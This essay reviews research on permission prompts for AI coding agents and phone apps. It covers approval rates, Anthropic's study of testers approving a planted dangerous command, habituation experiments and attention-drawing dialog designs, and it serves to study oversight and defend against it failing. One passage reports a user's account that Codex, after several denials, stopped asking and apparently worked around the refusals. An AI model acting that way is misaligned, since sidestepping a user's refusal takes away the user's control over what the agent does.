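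Most of the remaining disagreement comes from asking users only once. Someone who lets an app use their location to find a nearby shop has also let it do so at night, in the background, for advertising. The first request had a good reason, but the user never sees the later ones.

People also sometimes grant permissions they don't fully want, and a dialog that offers only yes or no records these as approvals. Bonné and colleagues found that people were uncomfortable with about 10% of their grants immediately after making them. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers described kinds of access that participants' apps already had, without saying that the apps had them. Participants were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of them. In Cao and colleagues' study, people said after 24% of grants that they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily.

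### Approval rates for coding agents

A coding agent's prompts also appear at the moment of use, so they have the context that Android's lists lacked. But they are far more frequent. A phone app usually asks once for each kind of data, while Anthropic's coding agent asks by default before running commands or changing files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Amazon's engineers write that when a user asked Kiro, their company's coding agent, to fix a failing test, it would stop for approval before running the tests, before editing the file and again before rerunning the tests.

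Users approve nearly all permission prompts. In Claude Code, they approve 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Giri and Raina's *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (November 2026) reports that users approved 97.1% of prompts during a week of sessions with Kiro's command-line version. Only 15.8% of the agent's tool calls led to a prompt that week, so users refused fewer than five of every 1,000 calls.

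These figures exclude actions taken while prompts were switched off, and prompts were off from the start in 13.4% of the Kiro sessions. The people who still see prompts may therefore be more patient or more cautious than the average user.

People refuse permission prompts on phones about five times as often as they refuse prompts from coding agents. But a phone app's maker may want data for its own purposes, while a coding agent is usually trying to do what its user just asked for. We'd expect people to refuse the agent less often even if they read every prompt carefully.

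For the same reason, a 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. One Amazon employee counted 15 approval requests while Kiro set up a workspace, all for basic steps such as listing files that a careful person would also have approved.

Two groups of users can have the same approval rate even if one catches every bad request and the other catches none. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 prompts are bad, and that each group approves 97% of prompts and refuses the other 300. A careful group might refuse all 100 bad requests, plus 200 harmless ones because they wanted the job done another way. A careless group might refuse 300 harmless requests and approve all 100 bad ones.

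Users who refuse 3% of prompts cannot be stopping every bad request if more than 3% of the prompts are bad, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many are. A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. Refusals appear to have fallen from 7% to 3% of prompts, judging by the older approval rate of 93% that Salerno and colleagues attribute to Claude Code. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing sensible commands.

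Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole job before it starts, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans. Users are evidently willing to say no, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does. They may reject it because they prefer another design, which has nothing to do with safety, and sending a plan back for changes is a normal part of the work. The contrast suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they miss.

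*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found a similar pattern when it surveyed 202 developers about how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* concludes that reviewing code and approving actions are separate checks. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review.

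### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

An approval rate is more informative when we know which requests should have been refused. Experimenters can make sure of this by planting bad requests. In Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 7 of the 18 actions in a simulated day went beyond the assigned task. But an approver may be happy for an agent to do something extra, so approving one of these actions is less clearly a mistake than approving a plainly destructive command.

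Anthropic used such a command in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran even if the tester approved it.

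Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command and 910 approved it. The margin of error for the block rate is about two percentage points either way. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so the lower figure may be closer to ordinary use. It is also close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. Testers and users are different groups, but the similar rates raise the possibility that testers late in a session treated a dangerous command almost like any other.

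Repeated exposure is a natural explanation for the fall, but differences between testers could also explain it. Anthropic's article does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, or how many testers had reached 50 prompts when it appeared. If it appeared after a set time, testers who clicked quickly would have answered more prompts before seeing it. The testers who saw it after many prompts would then include a larger share of careless people, and their rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had faded.

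The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The code was not theirs, they had no files or customers to lose, and they were being paid to get through a task. A tester could have read the command, understood it and approved it because nothing in a disposable environment seemed worth protecting. The experiment recorded only the final click, so its data don't distinguish that tester from one who never read the prompt.

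Other features of the study may have made the task easier than it is in real life. People who know they are being evaluated may try harder. The command was also clearly dangerous, while many harmful requests look ordinary. A tester who would stop a command that deletes a whole disk might still accept a standing rule to "allow python", which would permit the same deletion later. The study did not test such broad requests.

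Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells the automated reviewer that did so much better and published the result to justify making that reviewer the default. Amazon's figures likewise come from an announcement of an automated reviewer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that the new mode defeats malicious instructions planted in what an agent reads.

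With these reservations, the experiment gives the best available estimate of what uniform prompting achieves. It directly measures the chance of stopping a bad request, without estimating each step in the earlier formula. That chance is about 14 in 100 overall and 5 in 100 late in a session. Even if conspicuous treatment tripled the late-session figure, 85 of every 100 bad requests at that stage would still get through.

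### What practitioners say they weigh

Approvers themselves describe a more selective process. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of the practitioners in their survey about permission prompts and let them choose more than one answer. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many said they look for one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

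The respondents also said which circumstances affect their decisions. The table gives some of the answers that Salerno and colleagues collected.

| Effect on the decision | Request or circumstance | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1 |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2 |
| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded scope | 81.3 |
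| More likely to grant | Trusted tool or vendor | 57.0 |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2 |
| Less likely to grant | Request does not fit the task | 67.3 |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7 |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9 |
| Would never grant | Administrator rights (root or sudo) | 56.1 |

Practitioners thus claim to care about what makes a request broad, namely how far the access reaches and whether the task calls for it. About three-quarters (76.6%) say they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. In the interviews, several people said they also consider whether they could undo the action. One was wary of letting an agent delete anything and relied on backups and version history in case it did.

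Stating the scope clearly in a prompt would be enough only if people always behaved this way. These answers may overstate people's caution, because they are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media. Phone users overstated theirs. In Felt and colleagues' survey, 56.7% claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed in person could describe a case. The 13.6% of testers who blocked a dangerous command is also hard to reconcile with the 47.7% of practitioners who say they read carefully, even allowing for the differences between the groups.

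About a third of the practitioners (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so alike. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading nothing.

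Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A system that learns from past decisions might conclude that a user is happy for the agent to delete files, when the user was only tired or in a hurry.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and denied several of its requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals but could not tell whether the new method respected them. Agents are built to try another method when one is blocked, which is useful if the user objected only to a particular command but a problem if the user meant to rule out the whole approach. An ordinary "deny" button does not let the user specify which they meant.

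## Why repeated prompts stop being noticed

Someone who answers many permission prompts tends to look at each one less closely. Psychologists call this weakening response to repetition habituation, and it happens without any decision to stop paying attention. A dialog designed to stand out can become familiar too, so people may notice it less the more often they see it.

### A mental model of the dialog

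*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as an effect of memory. When a person first sees a dialog, the brain forms a mental model of it and unconsciously compares later dialogs with that model. If a new dialog is similar, the brain suppresses its response, and the person relies on memory instead of examining the dialog on the screen. A dialog that does not match the model gets attention again.

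A developer who has approved 50 commands answers the next prompt partly from memory, because the box, buttons and layout are the same even when the command is new.

Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. Habituation is a simple kind of learning that filters out whatever seems irrelevant, while a habit is a learned action, such as clicking "allow" whenever a box appears. Habituation can start early. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a warning had already weakened the second time they saw it.

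Attention recovers after a rest because the mental model fades, as other memories do. The next dialog then matches the model less well and seems less familiar. But the model doesn't fade completely in a day, so some of the suppression remains. Each further day of exposure should also make the model more stable, so that attention recovers less after a rest.

### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues tested this account by scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people at the same time each day for five consecutive days. The participants saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each. Of these, 160 were security warnings, and the participants rated how serious each one was.

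Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared in four versions: with a symbol, with a red background, jiggling or growing. Every warning appeared four times a day. The remaining 100 images showed ordinary software, and 20 of these were new each day, so the researchers could distinguish habituation from tiredness.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes rested on fewer points. The average number of these rests, called fixations, dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about 0.31 with each repeat of an unchanging warning and by 0.20 with each repeat of a warning that changed its appearance.

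In the eye-tracking estimates, attention recovered only partly overnight. Averaged over both kinds of warning, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations with each repeat, or 0.76 fewer over the three repeats in a day. Overnight they regained about 0.37, roughly half of the day's loss. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the loss but did not improve the recovery. The evidence on whether recovery shrinks from day to day was mixed.

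The participants in the scanner had nothing to protect and no requests to refuse. Also, people who look at a warning less may still respond correctly, because they recognise it at a glance and have already decided what to do. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured decisions.

### Three weeks of app warnings

This time the participants were students using their own Android phones. On each of 15 weekdays, they visited an app store, chose three of ten apps to install and ranked them. The researchers built the store but told participants it was independent and that they could not vouch for its apps.

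Before each installation, the store displayed a warning that listed the app's permissions. Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling web-browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on this list before they began. They also knew they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many apps with these permissions.

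Of the 134 people who started, 102 took part on at least seven days. The warning looked the same every time for 55 of them and changed every time for the other 47. The changing warning had 16 versions, half of them animated, with a new set of four every four days. Participants saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and about a third of all warnings contained a forbidden permission.

At first, both groups refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with changing warnings refused 76%, and the group with unchanging warnings refused 55%. Each additional warning reduced the odds of refusal (refusals per installation) by about 2.7% for unchanging warnings and 1.2% for changing ones. The odds roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, although that estimate is imprecise.

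These participants had an easier job than someone approving an agent's requests. They knew which four permissions to look for, and refusing one app only meant choosing another from the list. An approver has to work out whether a request is too broad, and refusing it may stop the agent's work. So approvers would probably do worse than 55% after the same number of prompts.

The frequency of prompts also differs. The average participant saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, and a developer with a busy coding agent may see that many in a day. Vance and colleagues caution that people may habituate differently when the same number of warnings arrives in a shorter time, so we can't assume that their three-week curve would have the same shape over one day.

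Participants may also have refused fewer apps over time because none of the risky apps did any harm, which taught them that the warnings were empty. But this was equally true in both groups, so it does not explain why one group refused so many more apps than the other. The appearance of the warnings evidently mattered too. Still, refusals fell by 11 percentage points in three weeks even in the group that saw 16 designs, so changing the appearance slows habituation but does not stop it.

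### Browser warnings in ordinary use

People do heed some warnings at very high rates. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often people clicked through a browser warning and continued to the website. They studied more than 25 million warnings, using data that Firefox and Chrome collected from consenting users.

| Warning | Firefox (% clicked through) | Chrome (% clicked through) |
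|---|---|---|
| Malicious software on the site | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Certificate error | 33.0 | 70.2 |

A certificate error means the browser cannot confirm a website's identity. The cause may be an attack, but it is often a badly configured server. Warnings about malicious software, by contrast, were nearly always correct, so people may have had good reason to treat certificate errors more lightly.

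That does not explain why Chrome's users clicked through certificate errors about twice as often as Firefox's. The two browsers' warnings differed in several ways. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title. Firefox also remembered an exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit.

Remembering exceptions affects measured click-through rates as well as people's attention. In an example from Akhawe and Felt, someone leaves one faulty website when warned but visits another nine times. Chrome, which warns on every visit, would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings, or 90%. Firefox, which remembers the exception, would record one in two, or 50%. Chrome also did not let users bypass warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its rate left out cases where people might have been careful. This could account for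 up to 15 points of the 37-point difference between the browsers' rates. The comparison supports the view that design has a large effect, but it does not isolate the effect of any single feature.

A comparison within Chrome gives better evidence about repetition. The most common certificate error made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time. Users clicked through about half of the warnings for the most common error within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

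The pattern is consistent with habituation, but the errors were not assigned at random, so it could have other causes. The common error might have occurred on less important websites, though Akhawe and Felt doubt this because Firefox showed the type of error only in a later dialog, and users confirmed that dialog at similar rates for every type. An expired certificate may also have surprised people because the site had worked before.

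### When a warning resembles something harmless

Habituation can also carry over to a dialog that a person has never seen. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a voluntary choice lowered the rate of consent, although social psychology research had suggested that politeness would raise it.

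Böhme and Köpsell suggest that licence agreements had trained people to click through. Users often can't continue until they accept such an agreement, so reading it seldom changes anything. The researchers inferred this training from the pattern of answers, since they did not control how many licence agreements anyone had seen before.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, did control the earlier exposure. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed the person's score, and the person had to click "continue". A simulated Firefox security message replaced the first score box for some people and appeared after 14 score boxes for others.

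One message that looked much like the score box asked to share the user's location. About 25% of people accepted this request when they saw it first, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 score boxes, as calculated from the published odds. Another message that resembled the score box asked to install a browser extension. Acceptance of that request rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that increase was weaker. Acceptance did not rise significantly for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet that could run code.

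To check whether the people who had seen 14 boxes were just tired or used to clicking, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 score boxes as at the start, which suggests that the similarity between the boxes and the security message mattered more than tiredness.

The four security messages also differed in what they asked for, so appearance may not fully explain the contrast between them. People worked under time pressure too, with ten seconds per picture. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later journal article with the same main title, strengthens the case with two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. Habituation to ordinary notifications affected warnings less when the warnings looked different or required a different way of responding. The article adds that this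 carry-over can occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

Software companies usually encourage developers to give dialogs a consistent look because people find familiar controls easier to use, but that consistency is a disadvantage for a broad request. If the dialog for the "repo" token has the same frame and buttons as the dialog for listing a folder, each folder approval makes the approver more likely to approve the token request without reading it. A red label inside the usual frame might not be enough, since most of the dialog would still match the approver's mental model.

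### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the burden of making many consent decisions, whereas habituation is a loss of attention to repeated prompts that look the same. A person who thinks carefully about 50 differently designed requests may be worn out without having habituated to any of them. Habituation can begin the second time someone sees the same box, even if they aren't tired.

After the European Union's data-protection law took effect in May 2018, more than 60% of popular websites in Europe displayed cookie notices. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that users soon grew tired of them. Some installed browser extensions that blocked the notices, and others called for a way to give or refuse consent once for many websites. Both approaches would reduce the number of decisions users face, which a more striking notice would not do.

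The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Changing how prompts look can slow habituation, but a tired approver still has to judge every request and may also find the changes irritating. Showing fewer prompts helps with both problems. The decline in blocking among Anthropic's testers may reflect approval fatigue (the same burden, caused by an agent's prompts) as well as habituation.

### Missing what is rare

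Even people who are looking for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

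*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the problem affects even trained radiologists and airport security screeners, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the leading explanation. Searchers need a certain amount of evidence before deciding that something is the target, and they limit how long they look. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they answer "yes". They can still tell a target from other objects about as well, but they more readily conclude that no target is there.

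Lapses of attention also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

An approver reading commands isn't searching a picture, so the percentages don't transfer directly. Feedback may also matter, since several earlier experiments found the effect only, or more strongly, when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Approvers seldom get such clear feedback, but they may still learn from a long run of approvals followed by working code that dangerous requests hardly ever come up.

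If bad requests are rare and every request gets the same prompt, approvers have trouble spotting the bad ones. Making broad requests conspicuous can help by putting the bad requests into a much smaller group, but only if a large enough share of that group is worth refusing.

### How many special dialogs a day

Suppose a developer sees 200 permission prompts in an eight-hour day, and one of them is bad. Assume, in the system's favor, that it always marks the bad one. The table compares a system that marks 1% of prompts with one that marks 20%. The fourth column gives the working day on which the developer would see the 71st special dialog, because an average participant in the three-week experiment saw 71 warnings in total.

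| Prompts marked | Special dialogs a day | Average interval | Day of the 71st special dialog | Share of special dialogs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4 hours | 36th | 50% |
| 20% | 40 | 12 minutes | 2nd | 2.5% |

At 1%, the special dialog interrupts the developer less often than warnings interrupted the participants in that experiment, and half of the interruptions are justified. At 20%, the developer sees it routinely, soon forms a mental model of it, and learns from 39 of the 40 special dialogs that the mark can be ignored. The bad request is again a rare target, this time among the marked requests.

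Keeping the share near 1% would be hard with current methods of recognising broad requests. With Ting Yan's classifier, which has a 4% false alarm rate, the system would wrongly mark about eight requests a day as broad, and only one in nine special dialogs would be justified.

A designer can reduce the number of marked requests by marking only the broadest, such as those for administrator rights or for a lasting rule that covers any Python code. Some moderately broad requests would then appear in an ordinary dialog, but approvers would be more likely to notice the remaining marks. This is worthwhile if the unmarked requests could do only limited damage.

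The Microsoft guidelines that Korka and colleagues summarise set a similar threshold for security warnings. A warning should interrupt people only when the software needs their involvement and they can realistically make a better-informed choice. Marking a request fails this test if nearly every informed approver would grant it, however broad it is.

Habituation carries over between similar dialogs, so a developer's exposure has to be counted across all the agents they use. If five agents each show two special dialogs a day in the same style, the developer sees ten a day, even though each agent uses them sparingly.

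## Making a broad request hard to overlook

A special dialog that appears twice a day still has to get the attention of someone who has just clicked through a hundred ordinary ones. Designers have tried colour, movement, delays and small tasks that a person must finish before the risky button works. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, call these devices attractors. They draw attention to the text that matters most for the decision, which in an agent's request would be the scope.

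The researchers tested these designs, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Colour: the important text appears in yellow on black, following an American standard for warning labels.
- Animation: a yellow highlight starts on a few words in the risky button and spreads to the important text over two seconds.
- Delay: the risky button stays off for some seconds while the animation runs. In one version, the important text vanishes and then reappears letter by letter.
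- Swiping: the person has to move the mouse across the important text from left to right before the risky button works.
- Retyping: the person has to type the important text into a box and cannot paste it.

The delays and chores hold up only the risky choice. Anyone who wants to refuse can do so immediately.

### A publisher called "Miicr0s0ft"

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran three experiments with people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first, they paid people to review three online games and didn't mention security. The third game's website secretly belonged to the researchers and showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. Each of the 2,277 people who reached the dialog saw only one version, with either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" as the publisher.

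With no attractor, 61% of people installed the software from the false publisher and 63% installed it from the real one, so the misspelling made almost no difference. Installations from the false publisher fell to 39% with colour, 43% with animation alone, 31% with animation and a five-second delay, 36% with swiping and 32% with retyping. With these designs, 56% to 70% of people still installed the genuine software. People told the two publishers apart reliably better with animation or retyping than with the plain dialog. Swiping produced a reliable improvement only when combined with the animation.

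The researchers also tried a small extra pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher's name and click "OK". It had little effect, since 55% of people still installed the false software. Adding an "are you sure?" box to an agent's request would probably work no better.

Even retyping did not stop everyone, and inattention wasn't always the reason. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and installed the software anyway, 23 could pick that name out of a list afterwards. In earlier trials, people who noticed the error but went ahead often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

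A change of wording also helped, without making anyone wait. When the researchers shortened the two options to "install the software" and "cancel the installation" and moved the security advice to a separate line, 48% installed from the false publisher and 77% from the real one.

### A request for all files and folders

The second experiment is the closest existing test of making broad requests conspicuous. It used the same cover story, but the game's website asked for "upgraded permissions". The harmless request was for a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, while the broad request was for access to all files and folders on the computer, far more than an online game needs.

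The researchers ran the experiment in November 2012, and 573 people reached the dialog. About 80 people saw each request in a plain dialog. The groups that saw an attractor were much smaller, with 28 to 37 people for each request.

An attractor can reduce grants of the broad request in two ways. It can make people notice how much the website wants, or it can simply annoy them until they give up. Annoyance should reduce grants of the cookie as well. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore compared the two requests using odds (the number of people who granted a request divided by the number who refused it):

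ratio = odds of granting all files ÷ odds of granting the cookie

A ratio of 1 means people treated the requests alike, and a lower ratio means they distinguished between them better. The percentages and ratios in the table are calculated from the counts that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues published. The fourth column covers people who granted access to all files and could not identify that permission in a list afterwards.

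| Design | Granted all files (%) | Granted the cookie (%) | Granted all files without knowing it (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 50.6 | 57.3 | 42.0 | 0.76 |
| Colour | 37.8 | 61.8 | 27.0 | 0.38 |
| Animation and 5-second delay | 27.0 | 36.1 | 18.9 | 0.66 |
| Animation and 10-second delay | 18.9 | 23.5 | 8.1 | 0.76 |
| Animation and gradual reveal | 32.4 | 43.8 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
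| Animation and swiping | 30.3 | 48.6 | 12.1 | 0.46 |
| Retyping | 7.1 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.25 |

When shown the plain dialog, about half of the people gave an unknown game website access to every file they had. Most of them (34 of 41) could not say afterwards what they had granted. Every design feature meant to draw attention to the broad request lowered the share of people who granted it, by 13 percentage points for colour and 43 for retyping.

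All the attractors except colour also made people less likely to grant the cookie. The clearest example is the ten-second delay, which cut grants of the broad request from 51% to 19% but also cut grants of the cookie from 57% to 24%. The ratio stayed at 0.76, the same as with no attractor, so people refused more often but were no better at telling a dangerous request from a harmless one.

Most of the statistical tests found no significant effect. When the researchers counted every grant, no attractor reliably improved the ratio. When they counted only the people who did not know what they had granted, retyping improved it (p = 0.014) and swiping came close (p = 0.054). But retyping's result was the only significant one in 12 comparisons with the plain dialog, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The paper concludes that attractors significantly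 reduced grants of "dangerously-excessive permissions", which is more than these tests support.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit, since a real improvement could easily go undetected with about 35 people in a group. Grants of the broad request fell enough with the delays and with retyping that chance is an unlikely explanation. It is still uncertain whether the attractors made people more discerning or just more likely to say no.

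Many people in the retyping group probably refused the broad request without reading it, because refusing let them skip the retyping. Of the 26 who refused, 15 could not identify the request afterwards, compared with 17 of the 40 who refused in the plain dialog. Refusing without reading still protects people's files, but it also blocks good requests.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the marked requests are bad. At the rates in the table, retyping stops about 43 more of every 100 bad requests than a plain dialog and loses about 34 of every 100 harmless ones. If half of the marked requests are bad, the approver loses fewer than one harmless request for each extra bad one stopped. If only 2.5% are bad, the approver loses about 30. Strong attractors therefore make sense only where the system marks few requests and is usually right to mark them. The percentages come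 from small groups, but this conclusion would hold even if they were off by a lot.

Colour, by contrast, had the second-best ratio, 0.38, and did not reduce grants of the cookie at all. If that result held up, a designer would have little reason to use anything more irritating, but nobody in this experiment saw the coloured dialog more than once.

These percentages don't apply directly to agents. Participants lost almost nothing by refusing, because they could skip the game and still get paid, whereas a developer who refuses an agent's request may have to do the work by hand. The request may also have looked odd, because desktop browsers did not normally show permission dialogs like this one. Roughly half of the participants refused it even in the plain dialog, while only 14% of the testers who saw a dangerous command in Anthropic's study refused it.

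### What survives repetition

To study how repeated exposure affects an attractor, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had to give up the realistic setting. In their third experiment, 872 people spent up to five minutes dismissing as many copies of one dialog as they could. A status line in the dialog showed how many they had dismissed, and only the "yes" button worked. After two and a half minutes, or after 22 dialogs in some groups, the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish the study early.

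With the plain dialog, which had no attractor, 14% of people followed the new instruction the first time it appeared. Colour had worked well at first sight, but within minutes it did no better than the plain dialog. At most 20% followed the instruction in any group that didn't have to wait, swipe or retype, compared with between 44% and 74% in the groups that did.

The comparison was uneven, because a dialog that takes longer to dismiss appears fewer times. People with the plain dialog saw it about 54 times, while people who had to retype the text saw it about six times. The study also had no group with little repetition, so it could not show whether an attractor resisted habituation or just started from a higher level.

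*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up study, fixed both problems. People saw the dialog 1, 3 or 20 times, or kept answering it for 150 seconds, before the status line changed. Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), gives the full results for the 2,567 people who finished. The table shows the share who followed the new instruction the first time, and the typical time taken to dismiss the last dialog before the change.

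| Design | After 1 dialog (%) | After 20 dialogs (%) | After 150 seconds (%) | Time for the 20th dialog (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 47 | 21 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Colour | 51 | 14 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Animation and delay | 83 | 60 | 44 | 6.8 |
| Gradual reveal | 77 | 55 | 56 | 7.0 |
| Swiping | 58 | 55 | 59 | 3.9 |
| Retyping | 71 | 87 | 87 | 12.9 |

The delays worked best at first but became less effective as people got used to them. Over 20 dialogs, their effectiveness did not fall reliably more slowly than the plain dialog's, although it stayed well above it throughout. Swiping and retyping did not become any less effective. This seems to be because a delay only gives people time to read, while swiping or retyping forces them to do something with the text itself.

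People responded more often to the retyping dialog the longer they had used it, whereas attention usually declines with repetition. Bravo-Lillo suggests that they grew tired of typing and became keener to find a way out. In the experiment, pressing "no" ended the tedious task. With an agent, pressing "no" may prolong the user's work, so annoyance could make an approver more likely to grant the request. The results for retyping therefore probably overstate how well it would work for agent requests, and the results for swiping may as well.

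Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original software in *Replication* (2019), comparing swiping with the plain dialog. At every level of repetition, more people again followed the instruction with swiping. But their share fell from 55% after one dialog to 37% after 20, compared with a fall from 28% to 15% with the plain dialog. Measured in odds, the two declines were about equally steep. The second study therefore replicated swiping's advantage over a plain dialog but not its resistance to habituation. Nobody appears to have repeated the test of retyping.

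Busse and colleagues then ran a version in which participants earned a bonus of up to 50 cents for accepting messages with the right signature, but lost all of it if they accepted one signed "Unknown". (The researchers offered everyone the full amount afterwards.) The bonus lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. In this version, swiping made a clear difference only for people who had first seen 20 dialogs. If a few cents can have such an effect, experiments without stakes may underestimate how carefully people read when their own files are at risk.

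### Android's settings page for all files

For years, Android has made requests for broad file access very conspicuous. Most apps that want photos or documents can ask for them in an ordinary dialog or let the user pick individual files. An app that needs nearly all files has to ask for "all-files access", which lets it read and change every file in the phone's shared storage, but not the private folders of other apps.

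An app can't get access to all files through an ordinary permission dialog. According to Google's *Manage all files on a storage device*, the app has to send the user to a page in the system settings, where the user turns on "Allow access to manage all files". CommonsWare's *All Files Access* notes that this switch is in a separate area of the settings called "Special app access". Because the user has to leave the app and perform a different action on a page that looks nothing like the usual dialog, a habit of tapping "allow" isn't enough to grant the access.

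Since May 2021, Google has also reviewed apps in its store that target Android 11 or later and want all-files access, before any user sees the request. An app qualifies only if its core function depends on the access and narrower methods won't work. Google lists file managers, backup apps and antivirus software among those likely to qualify. The review keeps the special page rare, which should help people notice it.

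Even so, reasonable people can disagree about what counts as necessary. In foobar2000's *MANAGE EXTERNAL STORAGE*, the developer of a music player argues that the app needs the access because it plays formats that Android doesn't recognise as music. They had tried Google's narrower alternatives and found them all "broken one way or another". A flat ban would settle the dispute in Google's favour, whereas the settings page lets the phone's owner decide once the app has passed the review.

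No published study appears to have measured how many users turn back when they reach the settings page, or whether those who continue understand the grant better than they would in an ordinary dialog. The experiments on attractors give some reason to doubt that the page helps. Users have to turn on a switch, but doing so does not involve the text that describes the access. An app can also tell its user to "tap the switch on the next page", and a trusting user can do so without reading anything.

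### Google's warning for unverified apps

Google takes a related approach to its online accounts. It classifies some permissions, such as reading a user's email, as sensitive or restricted, and it reviews public apps that request them. Someone who connects an app that hasn't passed this review may first see a full-page warning that Google has not verified the app. To continue, the person has to open an "advanced" section and follow a link.

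The extra page warns users that the app hasn't been reviewed, rather than that its request is broad. Once the app passes review, the warning disappears and the same scopes appear on the ordinary consent screen. An AI agent from an established company would usually have passed, so its users would see no extra warning even for a very broad request. The review may remove bad apps before anyone connects them, but there seems to be no public evidence on how the warning page affects what people grant.

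### Names that warn

A third approach is to put the warning into the name of a risky setting. Anthropic's Claude Code has a command-line option, "--dangerously-skip-permissions", that turns on a bypass mode in which the agent acts without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for containers and virtual machines that are isolated from the rest of the computer. A few safeguards remain, such as a prompt before commands that would delete critical folders, though users can turn that prompt off too.

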